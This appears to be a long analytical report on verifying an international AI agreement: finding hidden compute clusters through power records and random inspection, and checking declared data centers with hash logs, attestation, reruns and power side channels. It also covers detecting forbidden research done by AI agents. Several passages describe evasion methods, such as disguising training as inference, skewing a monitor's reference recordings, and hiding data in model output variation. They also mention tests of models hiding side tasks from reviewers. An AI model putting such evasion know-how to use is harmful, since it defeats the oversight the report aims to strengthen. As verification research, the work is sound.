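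The smallest cluster in the study has 16 H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips is rated at 10.2 kW, and real jobs use about 80 percent of that, so two servers draw about 16 kW. Cooling adds roughly 60 percent, for a total of about 26 kW. An average American household uses about 1.2 kW, so the cluster uses about as much electricity as 20 households.

Parshall concludes that such a cluster could not plausibly run on a home's meter. Businesses are harder to rule out, because about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average. Most of them use much less at night than during the day, whereas a training cluster runs constantly. Engineers measure this steadiness with the load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. It is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a training cluster.

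In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to check. The real number could be considerably higher, because many factories run day and night, while the sample came mostly from campuses and the data set behind it included only six industrial meters.

Utilities already search for hidden users of this size:

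- **Sacramento:** The city's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 3.8 kW, to help them find cannabis growers. The practice led to a lawsuit. A 16-chip cluster uses about seven times as much.
- **Malaysia:** The national utility detected 5,133 cases of electricity theft with smart meters between 2021 and 2025.
- **British Columbia:** By the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the utility BC Hydro. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kW. The utility says its smart-meter program cut theft by more than 80 percent.

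BC Hydro also drew up a material balance for electricity. At about 9,000 points on its network, it measured the power flowing toward customers and compared it with what their meters recorded. The difference, after allowing for losses in the wires, was probably theft. But theft had already begun to fall before this system came into use, so the system accounts for only part of the decline. It also finds only electricity that no meter records, so it would miss a secret data center that paid its bills.

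### Clusters that share a larger meter

A cluster is much harder to find if it shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that the extra use would attract attention unless the business used at least five times as much electricity as the cluster. This limits the number of possible hosts in the United States:

| Chips in the cluster | Power | Possible host sites |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 kW | About 235,000 |
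| 2,048 | 3.3 MW | Fewer than 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 32 MW | About 50 |

The last row represents a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the draft agreement's limit, completed in about two years. An H100 performs at most 1.98 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and Parshall assumes that training achieves 40 percent of this. Over 740 days, or 6.4 × 10⁷ seconds, one chip therefore performs about 5 × 10²² operations:

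10²⁷ ÷ (5 × 10²²) = 20,000 chips

At 1.6 kW each, including cooling, these chips would need 32 MW, well above the satellite threshold. (Koopmanschap and Barten assume only 1 kW per chip, so their 10,000 chips need 10 MW.) The 50 or so sites that could absorb such a load are mostly refineries, steel mills, chemical plants and other well-documented industries. Inspectors could visit them all.

Developers could make each site harder to find by dividing the same run among about 1,300 clusters of 16 chips, though far more people would then have the chance to report one. They would have 235,000 possible hosts instead of 50, but would need about 1,300 of them to cooperate. Parshall estimates that each cluster would also need a technician about once a year, and electricians and internet providers might notice the equipment.

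The study's most important omission is off-grid power, which Parshall leaves for later work. A cluster with its own generator would not appear in a utility's records. A large private power station is visible from above, as the turbines in Memphis were, but nobody has shown how a verifier would find a small one.

Parshall also assumes that the readings are honest. That is reasonable for a government checking companies on its own territory, but a foreign verifier would depend on utilities that the suspected state may own or control. The verifier would need its own meters or a way to confirm that nobody had altered the data. All the figures for buildings are American, and newer chips need less electricity for the same amount of computing.

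More frequent readings could provide another clue. During training, chips alternate between heavy calculation and lighter work, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pulse, every 10 to 16 seconds in the jobs Parshall examined. Parshall added recordings of these jobs to real data from two research sites in California. The pulse was often clear at a building's main meter, but it could disappear among other loads farther up the network. Even one false alarm a day on each of the roughly 200,000 local distribution lines in the United States would produce six million a month. For now, the method is better suited to checking a suspicious building than to searching a country.

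### Suppliers, permits and people

Data centers also leave traces in building permits and other local documents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's staff combine these documents with satellite images. They count cooling fans to estimate a site's power, though the true cooling capacity may be twice or half their estimate. While studying a Meta data center in Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

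Epoch AI expects to miss some obscure data centers, especially those below 100 MW. That figure is ten times the threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten give for satellites, and is probably a better guide to what a small team can find in practice. Epoch AI also works mainly in the United States, where many permits are public. A verifier would have fewer documents in a more secretive country.

An inspectorate could ask the makers of chillers, transformers and generators for their sales records. Unlike an order for a few air conditioners, an order for 30 MW of cooling equipment from a company with no obvious need for it would look as odd as Iraq's order for growth medium.

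*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence as the main ways to find hidden data centers, with satellite images as a supplement. The historical cases support this choice. Pasechnik revealed what Biopreparat's institutes were for, and a human source seems to have done the same for the tunnels at Fordow. But the paper focuses on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Human sources may be less likely to expose a small cluster, because it needs few staff and they may all be loyal.

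### How many buildings to inspect

Even after all these checks, inspectors may have a long list of possible sites and no good reason to prefer one over another. They can then choose at random. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates and 50 of them, or 0.5 percent, contain a secret cluster. Each visit has a 99.5 percent chance of finding nothing. For a 95 percent chance of at least one discovery, the chance that all *k* visits fail must fall to 5 percent:

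0.995^k = 0.05

k = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 598

About 600 inspections are therefore enough, although they cover only 6 percent of the sites. This calculation allows inspectors to pick the same building twice. If they never repeat a visit, Parshall's formula gives a slightly lower number:

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

If 50 of 10,000 candidate sites are in violation, and a visit to one of those 50 always reveals the violation, inspectors need to visit 582 sites to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

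The result depends heavily on how many sites are in violation and how thorough the inspectors are:

| Sites in violation | Inspections if every visit succeeds | Inspections if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 582 | 1,163 |
| 5 | 4,507 | 9,014 |
| 1 | 9,500 | About 44,000, including repeat visits |

Nobody knows the value of d. Hosts might remove or disguise the equipment before a visit, as Iraq and the Soviet Union did. A site hidden well enough to go undetected in one inspection may go undetected in the next too, so the last figure is probably too low.

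In the first example, inspectors who chose sites at random would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding a secret cluster with the 20 challenge inspections the draft agreement allows each year. With so few visits, they would need good information about where to go.

### Why smaller violations are harder to find

Parshall applies the formula to training runs that developers have split among clusters of 16 chips. Each cluster shares a meter with one of 235,000 larger users. The last row extends the calculation to the draft agreement's limit.

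| Size of run | Clusters needed over two years | Inspections a year for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | About 91,000 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A program of that size could probably catch the three larger runs, if inspectors never missed a run at a site they visited. It would be far too small to catch a run at the draft's limit, which needs only about 20 chips in two rooms.

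These figures support the main conclusion of Koopmanschap and Barten, who divide verification into three tasks: monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They argue that the search for hidden chips fails first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. A lower limit means inspectors must search for smaller buildings, which look more ordinary and are far more numerous, while declared chips are no harder to monitor.

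Koopmanschap and Barten also doubt that a verifier could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state worked hard to conceal it, though they think a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. Syria hid a reactor from inspectors for years, but it did not have to run the reactor, whereas a data center has to consume power and shed heat the whole time it is training a model.

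They are more pessimistic than Parshall about electricity records because they think a 100 kW load can't be picked out from those of millions of ordinary businesses. Parshall's work on load factors shows that a verifier could narrow this group considerably, at least for clusters with their own meters in a country with trustworthy data. Very small violations would still be difficult to find.

The claim that large data centers are hard to hide is therefore well founded, but this difficulty protects an agreement only while dangerous AI needs them. Better training methods steadily reduce the computing required. Parshall cites an estimate that they currently make training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over six years. If an agreement slowed the improvement to 50 percent a year, the same reduction would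 take about 17 years. Limits on research would give inspectors more time, but some of that research needs few chips and would also be hard to find.

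## Checking what a declared data center is doing

Even if inspectors found every data center, they would still need to know what the chips inside were computing. Western visitors had a similar problem at Biopreparat's institutes in 1991, because the same equipment could be used for medicine or weapons. AI chips are even more versatile, because they can switch from permitted to forbidden work without anyone touching the hardware.

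Computation also leaves less evidence than nuclear or biological work. Inspectors in Syria found uranium particles 17 years after Israel bombed the reactor, but a chip that finishes a training run overwrites its memory with the next job. The run produces files, but the operator can erase them, edit them or send exact copies abroad, and an inspector who arrives a week later may find no sign of the run.

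A verifier therefore has to collect evidence while the work is going on. The draft agreement suggests measuring power and network traffic and rerunning declared jobs. The verifier can also have developers hand over checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

Baker and colleagues divide the task into two parts, much as nuclear inspectors would. The verifier checks that the declared jobs ran as described (correctness) and that no other jobs ran on the same chips (completeness). Baker and colleagues point out that the system is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will target that one.

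### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash as the first.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The codes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

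| Entry | Job recorded | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday: chatbot service, 400 chips | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Tuesday: approved training, 200 chips | 7c1e | b093 |
| 3 | Wednesday: chatbot service, 400 chips | b093 | 41fa |

Suppose the operator later changes Tuesday's entry from 200 chips to 100. The entry's hash changes to, say, d258, which doesn't match the b093 recorded in Wednesday's entry. The operator can replace b093 with d258, but then the hash of Wednesday's entry is no longer 41fa. If the verifier received 41fa on Wednesday evening, the altered chain will not match it.

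*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, describes a log of this kind for updates to language models and calls undetected changes computationally infeasible. That is true only if somebody outside the operator's control holds a recent hash. Otherwise the operator can alter an old entry and recompute the hashes from that point on.

An intact log shows that nobody has changed the entries since the verifier received the hash, but the entries may have been false when they were written, and the operator may not have recorded all its work. If the operator trains a forbidden model on Thursday and records nothing, Friday's entry follows Wednesday's and the chain is still intact. The log helps with correctness, because the operator cannot keep revising its account as Iraq did, but it does little for completeness.

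The verifier can get a more complete record by using its own equipment to make it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a device that would hash all the data entering and leaving a data center. The operator would store the data, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. The verifier could later choose any hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Passive splitters on the optical fibers would let each side monitor the other's electronics, so neither would have to trust the other's processors.

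This device would prevent the operator from leaving a transmission out of the log, but the operator could still run a forbidden job and keep the results in the building or hide them in permitted traffic. A language model's text varies slightly in ways that a rerun cannot fully reproduce, and an operator could hide a message in this variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of one). If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, they could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. That is a worst case, and making the computation exactly reproducible would largely remove the leak. Nobody has yet built and tested the full device.

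### Attestation

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware or software about what it is running. In a typical design, a chip holds a secret key that its owner cannot read. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it is loading and signs the hash with the key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the hashes of approved programs.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which attestation covers each service's software image and permitted configuration. For the service that runs the AI model, it also covers the startup commands and the storage the service can reach. That service starts the model only after checking the AI chips' own attestation and confirming that their protected mode is on.

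A valid attestation shows that a device with the right key reported approved software. It may not show what the software was used for, because the same program can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore propose certificates, signed by the chip, that cover the code, the data and the resulting model together. These could also help show that the record of jobs is complete, but only if every chip had to issue one for every job and the operator could not turn the function off or delete a certificate.

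All of this depends on keeping the key secret from a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. Security hardware has a poor record so far. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security component. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

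### Rerunning a random share of the work

Rerunning tests whether a declared job really produced its declared result. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, does this in four steps:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments and saves the model at the start and end of each, along with a list of the data used.
2. The developer hashes these records, combines the hashes into a single one and publishes it.
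3. The verifier picks segments using a random number that did not exist when the developer published the hash.
4. The verifier loads the model from the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the saved end point.

The developer has to commit to its records before the verifier selects which segments to check, because otherwise it could prepare honest records for those segments alone. The rerun results will not match the records perfectly, since chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the verifier has to allow a small difference. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer may be able to exploit this allowance to fake records of training that never took place, and that verifiers need further tests to catch such forgeries.

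Suppose 1 percent of the declared jobs are false and the verifier reruns 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are honest is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, so the chance of selecting at least one false job is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

This result does not depend on how many jobs there are in total, provided there are many more than 300. It does assume that the operator fixed the list before the selection, that the selection was truly random and that a rerun always exposes a false job. The chance falls quickly if the circumstances are less favorable:

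| Situation | Chance that 300 reruns expose a false job |
|---|---|
| 1 percent of jobs are false and every rerun of one exposes it | 95 percent |
| 1 percent are false but only half of such reruns expose it | 78 percent |
| 0.1 percent are false and every rerun of one exposes it | 26 percent |
| The forbidden job is not on the list | 0 |

The calculation also counts every job equally, although one training run may use more computing than thousands of small jobs. If an operator disguises a large forbidden run as one of 10,000 declared jobs, 300 random reruns have only a 3 percent chance of including it. If the verifier selected random hours of chip time instead of jobs, 300 selections would again have a 95 percent chance of including a disguised run that took up 1 percent of all the chip time.

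In a very large data center, even a serious violation can be a tiny share of the work. A run at the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 350,000 hours at 40 percent of its top speed. A data center with 100,000 of these chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so one forbidden run of that size would use 0.04 percent of them. The verifier would have to rerun about 7,500 pieces of work a year, or 20 a day, for a 95 percent chance of picking part of that run. That may be practical if each rerun covers only a short segment. But reruns can't find work the operator left off the list, so the verifier also has to account for the rest of the chips' time.

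### Telling training from inference

The draft agreement generally permits inference and restricts training, so it would help if inspectors could tell from outside the chip which one it is running. The chip changes the model's internal numbers only during training. That step is limited by the speed of the chip's memory and causes a brief dip in power.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their software sorted training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

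They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, but adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A verifier needs its own probe because the operator's software reads the chip's built-in sensors and could report false or old data.

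This approach works less well against a disguise the verifier has not anticipated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the reverse, a monitor that records what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. In a test on one H200 GPU, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

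An operator could defeat the monitor by secretly training while the verifier was making the reference recordings. When training made up 5 percent of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. It still caught ordinary training, so a verifier who tested it only with ordinary training would have thought it worked. Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with work that closely resembles what a cheat would hide.

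An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. The experiment used one small model on one chip, with an operator who did not adapt to the detector. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying work by power use would be difficult against a well-resourced state. The newer results are encouraging, but they do not come from tests against such an opponent.

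A meter on the whole building would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter and looked for the regular pulse in power use that Parshall also studied. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the method still detected at least 87 percent of those runs over a day. In small-scale tests, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to train a model equally well.

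No one has confirmed these figures in a real data center. The method detects a regular pulse rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it. The simulated pulse came about once a second, but the jobs Parshall examined had pulses slower than the method looks for. A practical meter would have to search a wider range of pulse rates.

### How much work a power meter could miss

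Every operation uses energy, so total power use should limit how much hidden work is possible, but the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured it on Nvidia's A100 chip. Declared work in a common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the data. Hidden work in a more energy-efficient format could use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

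Suppose the operator declares work that could plausibly use 2.19 picojoules per operation but runs it at 1.10. Each declared operation then frees 1.09 picojoules, enough for about two hidden operations, and the meter shows nothing unusual. The free time on the chip also limits the hidden work. Given both limits, an inspector relying on the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster number format. In test runs, researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of that capacity.

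Rerunning the declared work would show how much energy it needs and reduce the upper limit to 34 percent, but only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployed method can establish independently. Under the most favorable assumptions, the limit falls to 5.9 percent.

If 5.9 percent of the work on 100,000 H100s were hidden, with each chip performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the hidden work could reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two days. This estimate extrapolates from one chip, and 5.9 percent is a ceiling that a cheat might never reach. Still, enforcing such a low limit requires much more precise accounting than power readings alone can provide.

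### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features on the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Other proposals add cameras, seals and resident inspectors.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Early versions on sale | Probably not secure against a state that owns the chip |
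| Network taps | Designed, with some parts already in use elsewhere | Misses work whose results stay inside |
| Power and other sensors | Tested on single chips and in simulation | Gives a poor estimate of the total amount of work |
| Cameras and seals | Usable now | Shows who touched the equipment, not what it computed |
| Inspectors | Usable now | Needs many people and cannot watch every job |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

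*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready to deploy, but says that the most demanding level of AI audit, which combines surprise visits, attestation and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the technical methods need years of development, but that states could often compensate by allowing more physical access.

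They also suggest making forbidden training impractical instead of trying to recognize it. A verifier could let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but severely limit their connection to the outside. Text from a chatbot would still get through, but not the much larger volume of data that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together. This is probably possible with minor changes to existing equipment. This approach would work better with a high limit on training than with the draft's low one, because 128 H100s working at half their top speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about three months.

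The layers are less independent than they look, because network taps, power sensors and cameras all fail if somebody adds a cable or a power supply that the verifier does not know about. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone else will secure the building. If two methods each miss 20 percent of violations, together they miss only 4 percent when the reasons are unrelated, but still 20 percent when the same hidden cable defeats both.

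Both sides also have to trust the monitoring equipment. The operator will worry that it contains a spying device, and the verifier will worry that the operator has tampered with it. In *Part III* of a series on verification hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor and that the system would lock if their outputs differed. They also propose taking apart one finished device in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would give a 63 percent chance of finding at least one.

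Reruns need computers that both sides trust. The operator will not hand its model to a rival government, and the verifier will not rely on the operator's chips. Baker and colleagues propose a small separate cluster, where the verifier supplies and secures the machines and the operator controls what information leaves. The verifier might learn only whether a job passed. No such cluster exists yet.

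As a fallback, Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest turning off any chips that nobody can check adequately and continuing to verify that they stay off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what a running chip is computing, but the owner loses the use of it.

### Old hiding methods under continuous monitoring

Cleaning up before a visit would become much harder, because a data center operator cannot take back a hash or power reading that the verifier already has. Soviet officials could prepare Biopreparat's institutes in advance because the visitors' evidence came from what they saw on the day. An operator could still delete the data a hash was computed from and blame a disk failure, much as Iraq said it had lost the one page of ventilation plans that inspectors wanted. The agreement should therefore require backup copies and count missing data as a failed check.

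Delaying entry would also achieve less. The delay at Abu Ghraib gave Iraq time to drive its calutrons away, but sensors already inside a data center would keep recording while inspectors were kept out. A cheat could still benefit from delaying the sensors' installation or from having them switched off for a long "repair". A verifier could require the chips to be off during any such gap in monitoring.

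Relabeling would remain a serious problem. Monitoring can catch an operator who declares training as inference, and a rerun can catch one who reports the wrong data or result, but neither reveals the purpose of a job that ran as declared. An operator could describe a forbidden experiment as routine testing, supply the real code and pass every rerun. Biopreparat's cover story worked in much the same way, since some of the civilian work was real. Detailed declarations help because inspectors can compare them with what they find, as they did with the declared piping at Fordow in 2023, but somebody still has to read the code and judge what it is for.

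A state can still limit access under continuous monitoring, because it has to allow the equipment in first. Governments will be most reluctant to do this at military and intelligence data centers, where an outsider could learn a great deal from the work itself. Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between openness and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Automated checks that report only a pass or a failure would reduce what a host has to reveal, but they would not help at a site where the host refused to install them.

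## Detecting forbidden research done by AI agents

Limits on chips and training runs would not stop AI from improving, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. The draft agreement therefore bans some research outright, even experiments too small to need approval. Hidden weapons research took a lot of people, and in most of the historical cases some of them eventually talked, but research by AI agents may need very few people.

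### What insiders gave inspectors

The Soviet biological program employed about 65,000 people, and Iraq's much smaller one involved more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. People like these could explain things that photographs and samples did not show. In Iraq, a human source identified equipment that American analysts had seen in images but could not identify. Pasechnik and Alibek gave similar explanations of Biopreparat's laboratories.

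Insiders also helped less directly. Iraq handed over half a million pages after Hussein Kamel left for Jordan, apparently because it feared what he might say. Other evidence survived only because individuals kept it, such as Vitaly Katayev's copies of Soviet memos and the tissue samples that two pathologists saved in Sverdlovsk.

An AI research agent has no career, family or travel for an intelligence service to watch. Its operator can copy it to get more workers, then delete it and its notes when the work is done. UNSCOM noticed that Iraq's staff list had no middle managers and inferred that Iraq was hiding people, but a project that relied on AI agents might really have no middle managers.

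Suppose that each person who understands a secret project has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. (The figure is invented.)

| People who know | Chance of exposure in one year | Chance in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 78 percent | 99 percent |
| 20 | 18 percent | 45 percent |
| 5 | 5 percent | 14 percent |

A rate of 1 percent may be far too high for a police state, since Biopreparat existed for 16 years before Pasechnik defected. But whatever the rate, fewer insiders mean a lower chance of exposure. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. At that ratio, 15 people could do the work of Iraq's 150 specialists.

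Those 15 might be easier to recruit as sources. Mulligan (2026) writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that many potential sources in AI are conflicted about their work, partly because of the dangers it may pose. Rewards could help too. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

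However, Mulligan, a former CIA officer, also expects AI to make surveillance much cheaper, which would make it more dangerous for a source to meet a foreign contact. AI could also help a fabricator with a plausible job title invent a secret project and keep up the story for years.

### How much research AI already does

A covert project would still need some human experts today. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* grades the company's own research by how much of it AI does. In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main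 internal platform. Anthropic used its own models to grade the work, so the grades may contain errors that those models share.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI, examined Anthropic from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup. According to Globaia, METR also found that AI mostly speeds up human researchers and cannot yet do major work on its own in the parts of model training that matter most.

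Models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and still do worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

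So people still choose most of the questions and decide which results to trust. Scher expects this to matter a great deal for verification, because a secret project needs both experts and chips until AI can do the research, and only chips after that. Claude's share of the work rose so quickly in 2026 that a verifier should not assume a secret project will keep needing experts.

### How much computing research needs

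Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, eight of them need about a day and a half:

10²¹ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 125,000 seconds ≈ 35 hours

Eight H100s fit in one server. About half of the innovations would therefore have fallen below both the draft agreement's limit on unmonitored clusters and the size at which a training run needs approval. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters worldwide.

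However, a small hidden laboratory would have trouble telling which of its ideas were good. Engineers at AI companies report that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations help much more at large scale. A project run by Claude agents in April 2026 shows that small experiments can produce strong results that don't fully hold at large scale. Anthropic asked the agents how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, less than the price of one H100. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

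Whether a shortage of chips would hold back automated research is disputed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's twofold speedup rules out the strongest version of the view that it would, because AI labor raised the pace of research without running into a shortage of computing for experiments. Davidson thinks such a shortage could still come later. The speedup happened at a company with enormous computing resources, so it is weak evidence about a project with a single server.

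### The 28 mechanisms

Scher describes 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on AI research and groups them by target. The last column here is about what would happen to each group if agents did most of the research.

| Target | Mechanisms | Effect of using agents |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers, intelligence on known suspects, searches for unknown ones, interviews, search warrants, orders from leaders to comply, lie detection, sting operations | Most lose value, because they depend on people who know |
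| Declared organizations (12) | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring of work computers, checks on chip design tools, checks on chip factories, statements signed by several employees, review of research plans, review before publication, education of researchers, record-keeping, tests for unexplained capability gains, controlled workplaces | Checks on code and records remain useful, while checks on staff lose value |
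| Declared chips (5) | Review of training methods, monitoring of inference, review of training data, monitoring for forbidden experiments, limits on which models may run | All become more important but cannot reach hidden chips |
| Spread of dangerous tools (3) | Preventing the creation of AI that can do AI research, preventing its spread, protecting algorithms and data | All become harder once capable models are widely available |

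Five of the 28, including all three in the last row, would make other states more confident, though they are not verification in the usual sense.

The mechanisms aimed at people seem fairly practical. Estimates of how many people can advance AI range from thousands (counting only technical staff at the leading companies) to tens of millions (counting every software engineer). Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable, which is few enough to monitor. A legal ban would also deter many of them. Scher guesses that total effort on the forbidden research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. The guess concerns people and companies that fear the law, which a government running its own secret project would not have to do.

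### Reading the code

Scher gives AI review of code the highest priority among the checks on declared organizations. An AI system would read an organization's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only what is relevant to the agreement, for example that the code contains a new training algorithm. This is a form of managed access, because the organization's other secrets stay private.

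Reading all the code is more realistic than trying to catch a small experiment by rerunning random samples of work. An experiment of 10²¹ FLOP takes one H100 chip about 350 hours at 40 percent of its top speed. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, that is 0.00004 percent of a year's chip time. Inspectors would need about 7.5 million random reruns a year for a 95 percent chance of picking any part of the experiment.

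Anthropic already has Claude read every proposed change to its code, so automated review is practical at a large company. When Anthropic looked back at past failures of claude.ai, it found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. It would have missed the rest, even though presumably nobody had been trying to hide them.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a harder test, in which models review an agent's actions for hidden side tasks. The reviewer's success depends on how capable it is compared with the agent. Inspectors would therefore want a reviewer at least as capable as any model the organization uses. They would also need proof that nobody had manipulated the reviewer and that it had read all the code.

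Scher also proposes checking the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods that were unknown before the ban. A secret team with one server might discover a better algorithm unnoticed, but it would have to show inspectors the algorithm to run it on a large declared cluster. The check would fail if the team also had a large hidden cluster, so it works best alongside the search for undeclared data centers.

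### Monitoring agents at work

AI agents are much easier for a verifier to monitor than human researchers, because most of what agents do passes through a computer as text. An agent's operator can record every instruction it receives, every command it issues and every result it gets back, whereas people can develop and discuss ideas without leaving a record. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

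Software could scan an agent's text for forbidden research as the agent produces it. Many AI companies already scan for other prohibited uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the software had scanned everything would be much harder. Users or agents might also disguise the work. And because running a capable model takes relatively few chips, the method gives high confidence only if it covers nearly all clusters.

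Inspectors could also receive too many alarms to investigate. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and its monitoring system blocked about 1 in 47,000 of them. That is more than 21,000 blocked decisions, or about 700 a day, at one company. These decisions were not necessarily dangerous, and the system was not designed to detect treaty violations. But inspectors who received alarms at a similar rate would need AI to sort them, and would probably investigate only a small share themselves.

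### Limiting which models may run

An agreement could try to keep capable research agents off the chips. Scher prefers a list of approved models to a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can reliably show that an unfamiliar model can't do AI research. Developers could try to make a model safe to approve by removing the relevant knowledge or training it to refuse such work, but neither method is robust yet. The agreement would also need a way to prove which model the chips were running. The nearest precedent is copy-protection software for films and music, which has a poor record.

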